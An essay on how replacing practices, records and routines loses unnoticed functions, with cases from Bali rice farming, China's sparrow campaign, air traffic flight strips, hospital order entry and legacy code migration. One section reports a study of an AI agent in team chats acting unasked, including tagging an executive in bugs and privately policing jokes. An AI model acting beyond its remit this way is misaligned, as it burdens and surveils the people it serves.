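A later and simpler model shows where such sensitivity can come from. Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, placed farms on a grid and let each choose one of four planting schedules. A farm's harvest is

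H = 5 − a / (0.1 + p) − b × w,

where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, w is the share of all farms on it, and a and b set the weight of pests and water shortage. In one of their simulations, a is 0.5 and b is 9.6. When farms choose at random, p and w are both about 0.25. Pests then cost 1.43 and water shortage 2.4, which leaves a harvest of 1.17. If neighbours all agree while the region as a whole stays evenly divided among the four schedules, the pest loss falls to 0.45 and the harvest rises to 2.15. But if the whole region adopts one schedule, water shortage alone costs 9.6, more than the entire crop.

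The useful pattern of irregular blocks appears only in a narrow range, where b is about 20 times a. Harvests rose quickly when farmers copied their best neighbour or the majority of their neighbours. Copying a random neighbour gave worse harvests, and copying the minority brought no improvement. Lansing and colleagues also compared the grid with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. In both, small patches were common and large ones rare, in similar proportions. The match is encouraging but not decisive, because many unrelated processes produce the same kind of distribution.

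### Why upstream farmers share their water

Upstream farmers get the water first, so it is not obvious why they would join a schedule that serves everyone. Lansing and Miller explain this with a game in which an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer each choose one of two planting dates. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses a share δ to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, each loses a share ρ to pests that move between the fields. The first number in each cell is the upstream farmer's harvest.

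| | Downstream plants early | Downstream plants late |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream plants early** | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| **Upstream plants late** | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The upstream farmer always prefers to plant together. The downstream farmer agrees only if pests are at least as bad as water shortage (ρ ≥ δ). When that holds, both want to plant on the same date but still have to agree on which one. A temple can choose the date without any power to punish, because neither farmer gains by ignoring its choice.

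Suppose the loss from water shortage, δ, is 0.3 and the loss from pests, ρ, is 0.2. The downstream farmer would now rather put up with pests than with water shortage, and the only equilibrium is for both farmers to choose planting dates at random. Their average combined harvest is 2 − δ/2 − ρ, or 1.65, although planting together would give 1.7. They can keep planting together if the upstream farmer releases some water. If the upstream farmer loses 0.12 by doing this and the downstream loss falls to 0.18, both lose less than the 0.2 that pests would take, so neither has a reason to switch dates.

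Lansing and Miller point out that more pests can also raise the combined harvest. If ρ rises to 0.4, the downstream farmer prefers to plant together and the total reaches 1.7. In this range, the threat of pests gives the downstream farmer a reason to cooperate, but someone trying to improve the system is unlikely to think of protecting it. A pesticide that cut ρ from 0.4 to 0.2 would look like progress, yet it would remove that reason and lower the total to 1.65.

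A 1998 survey supports the game's assumptions about farmers' motives. Researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Upstream farmers worried about the two roughly equally, while farmers in the middle and downstream parts of each subak worried almost entirely about water. Six of the subaks formed pairs in which one drew most of its water from the other. The contrast was sharper within these pairs, with the upstream subaks more concerned about pests. The survey took place more than a decade after the crisis, so it doesn't show what farmers believed in 1970.

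### Objections to the Bali account

Lansing and Miller treat the Green Revolution as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can learn from. It was a messy one, because the government changed the rice variety, the number of crops, the chemicals and the schedule all at once. Lansing and Miller note that the new varieties tend to be much more susceptible to pests. They also cite field data in which pest losses were around 1 percent with synchronised harvests and 50 percent or more with continual cropping. But continual cropping leaves no fallow period, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of resting the fields at the same time.

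The anthropologists Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo raised a related doubt. Pesticides kill the insects that eat pests, so spraying could explain some of the outbreaks. Research on Java had also found more of the wasps that attack planthoppers in fields with staggered planting, which suggests that a shared fallow starves the pests' enemies as well. Lansing accepted the point about pesticides but replied that sweep-net counts in Balinese fields in the 1990s had found fewer pests of every kind where subaks rested their fields together. The size of the area seems to matter. On Java, synchronised planting controlled pests over 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows, but worked poorly over thousands of hectares with long ones, probably because the pests' enemies recovered too late.

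Historians also disagree with Lansing about how far kings and nobles, rather than farmers, built and ran the irrigation temples. That disagreement matters for explaining why the temples exist, but has little bearing on what farmers would lose by abandoning the schedules. There is good evidence that coordination helps, but it remains uncertain how much of the losses in the 1980s came from abandoning it.

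### China's campaign against sparrows

China's Four Pests Campaign of 1958 is a clearer case of officials ignoring a function that experts had described. Mao Zedong had heard from farmers that sparrows ate grain, so he added them to a list of species to eliminate, alongside flies, mosquitoes and rats. The campaign replaced the practice of leaving sparrows alone. Volunteers smashed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of two billion sparrows killed in two years.

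Adult sparrows eat grain, but they also catch insects, which can make up 70 to 80 percent of their chicks' diet. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao of this before the campaign, citing Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered insect outbreaks, and had to bring the birds back from abroad. Zhu had identified the sparrows' function but had not measured its value, and he asked for more research into whether they did more good than harm. Mao went ahead, but after insects spread in 1959, scientists sent him a report with detailed data on what sparrows eat, and in 1960 bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list.

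Nobody had counted sparrows, county by county, before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues estimated where the birds must have been common. They combined modern sightings with data on soil, elevation, temperature and rainfall to give each county a score for how well it suits sparrows. They then asked whether harvests fell further in the counties with high scores. The average rice harvests per county, in tonnes, show the idea:

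| | 1954–57 | 1958–61 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less suitable for sparrows | 60,430 | 52,810 | −7,620 |
| More suitable for sparrows | 55,800 | 41,520 | −14,280 |

Harvests fell everywhere because the campaign to kill sparrows coincided with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced collectivisation and industrialisation drive. The drop was 6,660 tonnes larger in the counties that suited sparrows. After allowing for lasting differences between counties and for shocks common to all, Frank and colleagues estimate the extra loss at 8,130 tonnes. An increase of one standard deviation in a county's suitability for sparrows was associated with a 5.3 percent fall in rice and an 8.7 percent fall in wheat. The researchers attribute almost a fifth of the crop losses in the 1959–1961 famine to the killing of sparrows.

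The government made the losses deadlier by demanding more grain from the counties where sparrows had been common, just as their harvests shrank. It had expected harvests there to grow without sparrows. In 1960, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.3 additional deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6 percent of that year's average death rate. Frank and colleagues attribute about 1.95 million deaths to the campaign across the three famine years. They think the loss of sparrows probably would not have had such effects without the grain quotas. Even a planner who knew everything about sparrows and insects would have underestimated the harm without knowing how officials would respond to a bad harvest.

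The county comparison is fairly convincing for crops. Rice harvests followed similar paths in both groups of counties before 1958, and the result holds after controlling for how well each county suits rice and wheat. Sweet potato production rose where rice and wheat fell. This fits the pest explanation, because sweet potatoes grow underground and are less exposed to locusts. But hungry farmers might have turned to sweet potatoes whatever had ruined their grain, particularly since the government did not requisition them.

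The estimate of 1.95 million deaths is less certain. There are no systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the data don't cover that step in the causal chain. County histories with usable statistics cover only 58.6 percent of the agricultural counties. The total also depends on the assumption that harm rises linearly with the suitability score. When Frank and colleagues pool the years 1958 to 1961 and use the continuous score, they cannot distinguish the effect on deaths from zero, although comparing counties above and below the median does show a clear increase. It seems safer to conclude that the campaign contributed substantially to the famine than to rely on the exact figure.

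Reversing the change was much harder in China than in Bali. Balinese farmers had never stopped holding the ceremonies, so they still had the people and meeting places needed to agree on a shared schedule. China had few sparrows left to protect and reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

### Cattle as savings in Lesotho

In Lesotho, a country surrounded by South Africa, the people who understood the function of keeping cattle were the ones a rural development project wanted to change. The anthropologist James Ferguson studied the project in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990). The World Bank and the Canadian government supported it from 1975 in the Thaba-Tseka district. Its planners saw overgrazed hills and thin cattle that owners would not sell, and they blamed tradition and a lack of markets. They offered better breeds, fenced pasture and places to sell.

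Ferguson found that the owners already understood markets well. Most rural income came from wages that men earned in South African mines, and the men put part of these wages into cattle. By local convention, a man could buy cattle freely but should sell them only in serious need. This protected his savings from everyday demands while he was away, and the herd supported him when he could no longer work in the mines. Even thin cattle, though poor commodities, served this purpose reasonably well. Lending animals to neighbours also earned him standing and allies.

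The planners ignored this function, which any owner could have explained. It also benefited some people at the expense of others. Ferguson describes how the convention kept money from wives, who often had pressing uses for it, so a project that got cattle onto the market might have helped them. The project mostly failed to do this, and people cut the fence around the improved pasture and drove their own animals in. Ferguson's account therefore lets us predict the loss of the savings system, but he did not observe it. The case is good evidence that planners can misread a practice, but it doesn't show what happens when one disappears.

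### Formal credit and village ties

Microfinance comes closer to revealing a function that nobody knew about. People in poor villages borrow from friends and neighbours, as both lenders and villagers know, so we would expect people who take a bank loan to need their neighbours less. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (Abhijit Banerjee, Emily Breza, Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects went further than this.

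Researchers mapped relationships in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka by asking people whom they visited, borrowed from and went to for advice. A microfinance lender then entered 43 of the villages. When the researchers returned, social networks had shrunk more in those 43 than in the other 32. Ties between two households that were both unlikely to borrow from the lender were at least as likely to disappear as ties involving likely borrowers.

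The lender had not chosen the 43 villages at random, so something else about them might explain the difference. The researchers therefore looked at Hyderabad, where another lender had opened first in 52 neighbourhoods chosen at random from 104. Years after that lender had entered the rest, people in the early neighbourhoods had fewer relationships, and this was again true of people unlikely to borrow.

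Banerjee and colleagues suggest that many ties begin and survive through chance meetings. If people with access to loans spend less time socialising, everybody else meets fewer people. The households least likely to take a loan lost the most informal borrowing, and with it some of their protection against a bad month. The habit of asking around for money thus seems to have helped maintain a network that served people who were not involved in the loan. Asking borrowers or loan officers beforehand probably would not have uncovered this, because each saw only their own dealings.

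Researchers could detect the harm because they had recorded the networks before the change. Without that baseline, a villager might have noticed that people visited less often, but would have had little reason to connect this with a lender they had never used. An evaluation covering only borrowers would therefore have missed part of the harm. The loans also had benefits, so this doesn't show that microfinance did more harm than good.

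### Cooking smoke and malaria

People also credit practices with functions that they probably do not have. Many households in Africa and Asia cook indoors over open fires, and the smoke damages people's lungs. The World Health Organization attributes roughly three million deaths a year to household air pollution. But many people believe that smoke keeps mosquitoes away, which raises the worry that cleaner stoves would expose families to malaria. The idea is plausible, and a stove designer might overlook such a side effect.

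Smoke from certain plants repels mosquitoes, but when Biran, Smith, Lines and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research in *Smoke and malaria*, they found little evidence that ordinary cooking smoke protects people from malaria. Later survey data on 85,263 children in 17 African countries point the same way. In *Cooking outdoors or with cleaner fuels does not increase malarial risk in children under 5 years*, Woolley, Bartington, Pope and colleagues (2022) found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of malaria were 57 percent higher among children in households that cooked with wood, charcoal, other solid fuels or kerosene than among those in households that used cleaner fuels.

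Smoke is unlikely to cause malaria, and the gap probably reflects poverty that the adjustment did not fully capture, such as houses with more openings for mosquitoes. The same weakness means that the survey can't rule out a small protective effect, but a bed net is a functional alternative that prevents malaria better without harming anyone's lungs. Local people and some experts had suspected in advance that the smoke served a function, and keeping the fires for that reason would have led to deaths.

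### How often does removing a practice do harm?

Bali and the sparrow campaign are famous because they went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often replacements go wrong. Suppose that planners replace 1,000 practices and 50 of the replacements destroy something valuable. If writers cover 25 of these failures and one of the 950 harmless replacements, someone who reads all 26 accounts will see a failure rate of 96 percent, when the real rate is 5 percent. Judging the Green Revolution by Bali alone would be misleading in the same way. The same kind of package that failed there replaced old farming practices across much of Asia, and *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail* credits it with preventing severe famine in India.

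Hindsight also affects our picture of who knew what. After a disaster, historians look for people who predicted it and usually find some. They rarely look for people who warned against a vaccine or a new plough and were wrong. So we can't judge how much trust a typical warning deserves from the fact that somebody warned the planners in both Bali and China. Zhu Xi's warning deserved more trust than most because he named a mechanism, the diet of young birds, and a precedent that others could check.

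Other losses are never recorded. If Banerjee and colleagues had not mapped the villages' social ties in advance, probably nobody would have noticed that ties weakened among people who never borrowed, and there may be many similar losses that nobody has measured. The true rate of harm could therefore be lower than the famous cases suggest or higher than the known cases show. To estimate it, researchers would have to choose a sample of replacements before anyone knew the results, measure more than the stated objective, and follow the harmless replacements as carefully as the disasters.

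## What do workplaces lose when new systems replace their records and routines?

The official purpose of most workplace records is to store information, but people also use them to show who is responsible for a task, to warn colleagues, and to defend themselves if something goes wrong. A new system that stores the same information more neatly looks like an improvement, even if it doesn't serve these other functions. Staff could describe many of them, but the people who commission the system ask only what data it must hold.

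### Clinic records and doctors' notes

In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat by studying the clinic's files, which were full of gaps. Garfinkel (2000) recalls in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a 1967 chapter, that after a first attempt the researchers decided to use only coders with a degree in sociology and let them draw inferences.

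Garfinkel argued that the clinic had good organisational reasons for keeping such bad records. Staff wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic and its patients, so a few words were enough. Brief entries also protected the staff. Nobody could know what a future complaint or inquiry would be about, and a detailed entry might commit the writer to something awkward, while a brief one left room to show later that the clinic had treated the patient properly.

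Making every field compulsory would produce fuller files, but staff might enter safe phrases from which researchers would learn even less. Garfinkel's explanation is plausible, though he did not test what would happen if the clinic changed its forms. It's also unclear whether this protection should be kept, since a vague file can hide evidence of poor treatment from a patient who complains.

Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied the opposite case, in which British general practitioners received a computer system designed to improve their records, provide precise data and feed a national database. The subtitle of *Documents and professional practice* (Heath and Luff, 2000) reverses Garfinkel's phrase: "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records. The system made doctors go through the record in a set order, separated items that had been together on the paper card, and limited the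 length of entries. Doctors responded by keeping both paper and computer records, and neither was satisfactory.

Heath, Luff and Sanchez Svensson (2003), in *Technology and medical practice*, report that many doctors were still updating the paper notes after years of investment and software improvements. They explain this by how doctors use notes in consultations. A doctor glances at the last entry before the patient sits down to guess why the patient has come and decide how to begin. Patients also watch the doctor, and may hold back their main point until the typing stops. The record therefore affects the conversation as well as describing it afterwards.

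Habit might also explain why doctors kept the paper. But keeping it did not preserve its earlier function, because part of each patient's history was now in the computer and a doctor could no longer rely on the card alone.

### What air traffic controllers did with paper strips

Air traffic control is a more detailed example, because researchers spent months watching controllers use a record that engineers wanted to replace. This record, the flight strip, is a narrow piece of paper that shows an aircraft's identity, planned route, altitude and expected times. At the control centre near Paris that Wendy Mackay studied, a printer produced a strip several minutes before each aircraft arrived. Controllers put the strips in holders on a board beside the radar and wrote on them as they gave instructions to pilots.

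In *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay (1999) describes four months with one team at this centre, including nights and weekends. She and her colleagues made timed notes of over 100 hours of work and filmed almost 50 of them. Engineers had told her that the strips mattered for the information printed on them, but her observations suggested that handling the strips mattered too.

| What controllers did | What it contributed |
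|---|---|
| Took a new strip from the printer and placed it in a holder | Made them register that another aircraft was coming |
| Put two strips side by side, or pushed one out of line | Marked a possible conflict or a task to remember |
| Picked up a strip when dividing the traffic with a colleague | Showed everyone who was now responsible for that aircraft |
| Placed a strip at the edge of a colleague's view, or right on top of the board | Signalled how urgent a problem was without interrupting |
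| Touched and rearranged the strips when taking over a position | Helped them absorb the current traffic |

For several of these functions, moving a strip mattered more than where it ended up. A program that sorts the strips perfectly would save the controller that effort, but it might also remove the moment when the controller takes notice of the aircraft. The routine of checking each aircraft on the radar and then on the strips also kept controllers alert when traffic was light. Several controllers distrusted tools that would take over this routine at busy times, because they feared it would then be too easy to stop paying attention at quiet times.

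Mackay also visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. At Maastricht, her host said that controllers had moved from paper to electronic strips. Over two days she saw only one person use the electronic strips, a student taking his qualification test. The controllers said the strips were useless because they arranged themselves automatically. Every controller wrote notes by hand on a pad made from the backs of old paper strips. One said that she didn't always reread her notes, but that writing them helped her remember her decisions.

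Maastricht had much simpler traffic than Paris, so this does not prove that controllers need strips everywhere. Aircraft in Maastricht stayed in a controller's area for two to five minutes, compared with an average of 25 minutes or more in Paris, and controllers could mostly react to what they saw on the radar. The strips may have had functions in Paris that hardly mattered in Maastricht.

Paper strips also cause problems. Mackay heard of a busy student who stuffed a strip in his pocket and then forgot where it was, and of a strip that fell unnoticed when one tower controller threw it to another. Computers also can't warn of collisions using information that controllers write only on paper, such as a change of altitude.

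The observations are good evidence of how controllers used strips, but they don't show how much safety would suffer without them. Accident figures wouldn't show this quickly either. French civilian controllers had never been held responsible for a fatal accident, so a new system could weaken a safeguard for years before anyone saw the result. Researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration tested this more directly by having controllers handle simulated traffic without strips. The controllers compensated by calling up flight plans on their screens more often, and the researchers found no clear drop in performance. That is reassuring about ordinary traffic, but a simulation may not include the power failures and unusual flights when paper is most useful.

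### Which functions electronic strips could keep

Mackay thought that radical changes to these work practices would almost certainly miss some of the safety they contained. She recommended keeping the paper and connecting it to the computer. *Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) describes a year spent developing such ideas with controllers. *An Augmented Stripboard for Air Traffic Control* (Médini and Mackay) describes one prototype, which had a different resistor in each plastic strip holder. Contacts along the frame of the board detected where each holder was, so the computer could follow the strips while controllers went on moving them by hand.

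Berndtsson and Normark (1999) were more hopeful about replacing the paper. In *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, they studied the Copenhagen control centre, where controllers used paper strips together with a flight database and a closed-circuit television system. All three were due for replacement. Berndtsson and Normark concluded that further computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways these tools coordinated the work.

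Later experience supports them more than it supports the strongest warnings. Oslo's Gardermoen airport developed an electronic strip system in 1999 and has used it since controllers started work there. According to *Designing Electronic Flight Strips for Air Traffic Control*, the system has changed only slightly. Touch-screen designs elsewhere let controllers drag strips into their own order, push them out of line and pass them to a colleague. These features are functional alternatives for several rows of the table. The feel of a full column of strips under the hand is harder to reproduce, as is the ability to keep working when the power fails.

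The Maastricht screen and a touch-screen board can hold the same data, but the Maastricht screen arranges the strips for controllers, while the touch-screen board lets controllers arrange them. A specification that lists only data fields would leave out this difference.

### Hospital order entry and patient deaths

Hospitals went through a similar change when doctors stopped writing orders for drugs and tests on paper and began entering them in a computer. The manifest function of the new systems was to prevent errors, such as those caused by illegible handwriting. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Ross Koppel and colleagues looked for errors that such a system might introduce. At a large American teaching hospital, they surveyed 261 junior doctors, held five focus groups and 32 interviews, and followed doctors and nurses at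 work.

They found 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. In one, the screen listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram tablets, a doctor might order 10. In another, the hospital still put reminders to renew antibiotics on the paper charts, but doctors overlooked them because they now worked on the computer and no longer had a reason to look at the charts.

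Koppel and colleagues identified risks but did not count injuries. They also did not measure how many errors the hospital had made when it used paper, so their study can't show whether the system did more harm than good.

Yong Han and colleagues (2005) studied mortality after the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerized order entry across the hospital in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* compares children transferred from other hospitals in the 13 months before the change with those transferred in the five months after it.

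| | Children | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,394 | 39 | 2.80% |
| After | 548 | 36 | 6.57% |

At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died, instead of 36. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change as before it (95 percent confidence interval, 1.94 to 5.55).

The researchers described several routines that the change had disrupted. Staff used to write orders while a very sick child was still on the way, so that drugs could be ready on arrival. With the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital also moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. And because doctors now typed orders at a computer, often away from the bed, they had fewer chances to talk to the nurse who would carry out the orders. Writing orders on paper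 had brought doctors and nurses together, although the order form was officially only for recording the instruction.

Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) then examined the same commercial product at a children's hospital in Seattle, in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation: No Association With Increased Mortality Rates in an Intensive Care Unit*. They compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after, covering 2,533 admissions to intensive care. The death rate fell from 4.22 to 3.46 percent, which could be due to chance. The ratio of actual deaths to the number expected given how ill the children were fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Among the 284 children who came from other hospitals, the group most like Pittsburgh's, the death rate fell from 9.6 to 6.3 percent.

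The Seattle results make it unlikely that the software would raise mortality in every hospital that installed it. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited careful design, preparation and support. But we can't tell from comparing the two hospitals which difference mattered. The Pittsburgh hospital changed its ordering, pharmacy arrangements and admission routine at about the same time, and it had only five months of data afterwards. The two studies also covered different groups of patients, and neither compared its patients with similar children at a hospital that kept using paper. Something other than the software could have caused some of the rise in Pittsburgh.

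The line between software and implementation is also blurred. A rule that blocks orders until a child is registered is part of the program, but a hospital can often change the rule or register the child early. The setting can matter a lot too. Heath and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of two British kidney units that received the same computer system. In one, the consultants liked it, but some nurses resisted it because it gave them little practical help. In the other, the nurses welcomed it and used it intensively, while the consultants became increasingly hostile. To predict what it will lose, a hospital therefore has to study its own routines, because it can learn little about them from another hospital's success with the same product.

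### AI agents in team chats

AI agents now take part in workplace routines that earlier software did not handle. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Team Agent, an AI system that a large technology company placed in the shared chats and documents of more than 20 teams. It could answer questions, file software bugs, schedule meetings and comment on documents, often without being asked. The agent upset practices that the teams had never written down, even though it did not replace any practice outright.

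Team members knew that many files in a shared folder were old drafts or passing ideas. The agent treated them all as current, and in one team it left a series of comments about supposed contradictions between versions. Developers lost working time the next morning checking the pile of notifications. The agent also turned casual brainstorming into formal documents that nobody wanted, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

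When a question in a team chat has no reply, everyone can see that someone still needs help. One participant reported that when the agent responded first, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, even though the agent hadn't helped. Emoji reactions caused similar confusion, because people used them to show that they had seen a message or taken care of it. Like picking up a flight strip, a reply or an emoji could show who had taken on a problem.

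The agent also affected what people were willing to say. It sent private messages about the tone of jokes, and some participants felt watched. One group moved its hiring discussions to a chat without the agent. A manager who judged the main chat by its tone or length might think it had improved, even though the candid conversation had only moved elsewhere.

The agent also had successes. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved it. It persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move their discussion to a side thread. Some participants valued their agents highly, so the study does not show that teams would be better off without them.

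Qadri and colleagues learned about these practices by interviewing 17 people from 11 teams for an average of 45 minutes each. They asked each person to describe a specific occasion when the agent had done harm, including what had broken down and what had followed. They deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so we can't estimate from the interviews how common each problem was. The account of unanswered requests for help comes from one person. To test it, the company could compare how often and how quickly colleagues answer such requests before and after an agent joins a chat.

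Some of the informal work goes into getting an AI system to function at all. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's account of a project at an Australian university to let non-technical staff question Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. The full log for a single faculty would exceed 35,000 rows a year, more than the model could take in at once, so a member of the project wrote a program that combined and summarised the data before it went to Copilot. They also spent months dealing with colleagues' fears for their jobs, a manager's objections and a slow approval process.

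This evidence comes from one participant's field notes and emails, and the manager would probably describe the dispute differently. But it shows work that people would not see in a demonstration of the finished chatbot. Someone who saw only the chatbot's correct answers might conclude that Copilot could handle the log on its own, and might drop the summarising program as an unofficial extra.

### What requirements documents left out

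Mackay found that air traffic engineers drew up requirements for new systems from official rules and written documentation, divided the work into separate tasks, and usually gave each task to one controller. That made the software easier to design but left out how controllers checked and helped one another. One controller told her that following the official rules exactly could cut traffic by half or more. This is only one person's claim, but it suggests how much of the real work the rules left out. The official inquiry into the failure of the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system similarly blamed a poor understanding of the dispatchers' work.

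Watching the work corrected even what people inside the organisation believed about it. Mackay's host at Amsterdam's approach centre told her that controllers never wrote on strips any more, but let her take about 50 used ones, and controllers had written on 80 percent of them. In Paris, she also checked her understanding by showing controllers edited clips of their work. They explained their practices unusually well, which she attributed to their constant training of students.

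Some researchers also had a baseline, like the one that revealed the lost ties in Karnataka's villages. Greatbatch, Heath and colleagues (1995), in *How do desk-top computers affect the doctor-patient interaction*, filmed consultations in a general practice before and after it got a computer.

Some functions were visible only outside the normal routine. Controllers wrote strips by hand when the printer broke down, and for planes carrying parachutists, which filed no regular flight plan. At night, two controllers who each handled half the traffic always sat side by side, partly to make sure that neither fell asleep. A designer who saw only the daytime rota might put them in separate rooms.

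Workarounds pointed to functions that a new system had already failed to supply. The pads at Maastricht, the sticky notes on the radar screens at Amsterdam and the paper cards that doctors kept using all gave clues about what the new system lacked, once people were asked what they used them for. Without that question, they looked like resistance to change. Not every workaround protects something valuable, though, since people also use them to avoid supervision or save themselves trouble.

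These methods tend to produce a long list of possible functions without showing which matter most. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues tried to narrow the list for American control centres in *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?* Expert observers recorded about 220 hours of live traffic at five centres and identified the markings that were both frequent and important. Controllers believed these markings helped them remember and communicate. *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic* (2004), by the same team, recommends prioritising the changes when designing automation. That is sensible when nobody can preserve everything, but frequency is a poor guide to a strip's value as a backup, because controllers may seldom need to write one out by hand but have to do it at once when the printer fails.

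## Can coding agents keep the unwritten rules of old software?

Old software is an easier case than a control room or a clinic, because a program contains instructions for everything it does. A coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs code with little supervision, can read all of those instructions. Companies now use such agents to translate old programs into modern languages. In tests so far, agents found many of the unwritten rules but often failed to carry them into the new program.

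### How programs acquire rules that nobody wrote down

An implicit rule is an unstated requirement that old software enforces. Many of these rules are in defaults, exception handlers and settings. For example, a billing program might charge domestic tax by default when the country field is blank. An exception handler, the code that runs when something goes wrong, might put failed payments in a queue that a clerk checks each morning. A setting might add an approval step for one large customer.

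An unwritten rule in old software often serves a forgotten function, since somebody usually added it for a reason. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, recall a translated telecom program that compiled without errors but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts. The exemption had been in use for fifteen years.

Other rules began as accidents. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes "broken-as-usual" behaviour, which the designers did not intend but which has become part of the system over time. Hyrum's law explains this as a result of scale. With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever is in the documentation. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) uses the term "de facto specs" for properties that users rely on but no specification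 mentions.

Suppose a report lists unpaid bills from oldest to newest only because the database stores them that way. A clerk who starts at the top of the list each morning will chase the oldest debts first. The programmer never intended this, and the clerk may never have noticed it, so it is a latent function in Merton's strict sense. A new database that returns the same bills in a different order would remove it.

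Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users complain, usually quickly, when a change breaks something they rely on. These complaints can also force programmers to keep behaviour they would rather drop. But complaints arrive only after the replacement, and only from people who notice the loss. The clerk with the reordered list might collect less money without noticing.

### Characterization tests and side-by-side runs

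Before programmers change an old program, they can write tests that record what it does. Michael Feathers calls these characterization tests, and *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes his recipe. The programmer runs a piece of the code, writes a test that is sure to fail, reads the real result from the failure message, and changes the test to expect that result. The programmer then repeats this for other behaviour.

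Suppose nobody remembers how a program calculates late fees. A programmer runs it on a bill of 200 euros that is 40 days overdue and writes a test that expects a fee of zero. The test fails and shows a fee of 12.50, so the programmer changes the expected value to 12.50. If a new version later charges 12.00, the test will fail again. Feathers stresses in *Characterization Testing* that such tests describe what a program does and do not certify that it is right. The fee of 12.50 could be a mistake.

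A side-by-side run compares the old and new versions by giving both the same inputs. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes this being done at American Express with a 33,429-line program in COBOL, a business language from 1959. Coding agents helped build 849 test cases, which exercised 78.1 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths that its conditions create. The comparisons exposed 61 defects in the Java version, and after repairs the two versions agreed on all 849 cases.

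To test how strong this evidence of agreement was, the team planted one defect in each of 450 copies of the Java program and ran the comparison again. It caught 214 of the defects, or 47.6 percent. The table shows some kinds of defect, counting only those in code that the test cases reached.

| Planted defect | Reached by a test case | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted an instruction to save a record | 43 | 43 |
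| Deleted a call to another part of the program | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed a condition | 42 | 39 |
| Swapped "and" with "or" in a condition | 45 | 13 |
| Changed the precision or rounding of a calculation | 35 | 0 |

The comparison was good at catching missing steps but poor at catching altered ones. Most of the missed defects the team examined would have shown up only with inputs that none of the relevant test cases contained. A change in rounding, for instance, may matter only when an amount falls exactly halfway between two cents. The overall 47.6 percent depends on the mix of defects the team chose to plant, so it does not estimate how many real mistakes such a comparison would catch.

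Ferenczi and colleagues also accepted only test cases in which the program finished successfully, which left out error scenarios. This is a serious gap for studying implicit rules, because exception handlers are one place these rules accumulate.

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to try. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python and either proves that the translation matches the tool's own model of the COBOL or produces an input on which the two differ. The proof depends on that model being accurate and covers only the behaviour the model includes.

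Characterization tests and side-by-side runs share this second limit. A nightly billing program might always finish by two o'clock, and another program might collect its file at three. A new version that produced an identical file at four would pass every comparison of outputs but miss the collection. Neither method can show which behaviour matters, so both treat a safeguard and an old bug alike.

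### Moving a shopping-mall system out of Visual Basic 6

The most direct evidence on implicit rules comes from Alves, Politowski and Montandon's *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026). They used a commercial system for running shopping malls, written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft has discontinued. The system had been in use for over two decades and served more than 200 clients. They chose 12 features from two modules, one that measures each shop's water and energy use and one that handles purchases.

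The engineer who maintains the system first catalogued 331 instructions in the old code. Of these, 160 were rules, such as validations and calculations, and 171 were database operations. In April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrote each feature in C# using Opus 4.6. It had the complete old code for each feature and could revise its own work, but nobody gave it feedback. A rule counted as equivalent only if the new version behaved exactly like the old one, and a database operation only if both versions stored the same data.

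| Complexity of feature | Rules kept | Database operations kept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (6 features) | 83% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium (4 features) | 85% | 77% | 81% |
| High (2 features) | 42% | 51% | 47% |
| All 12 | 69% | 71% | 70% |

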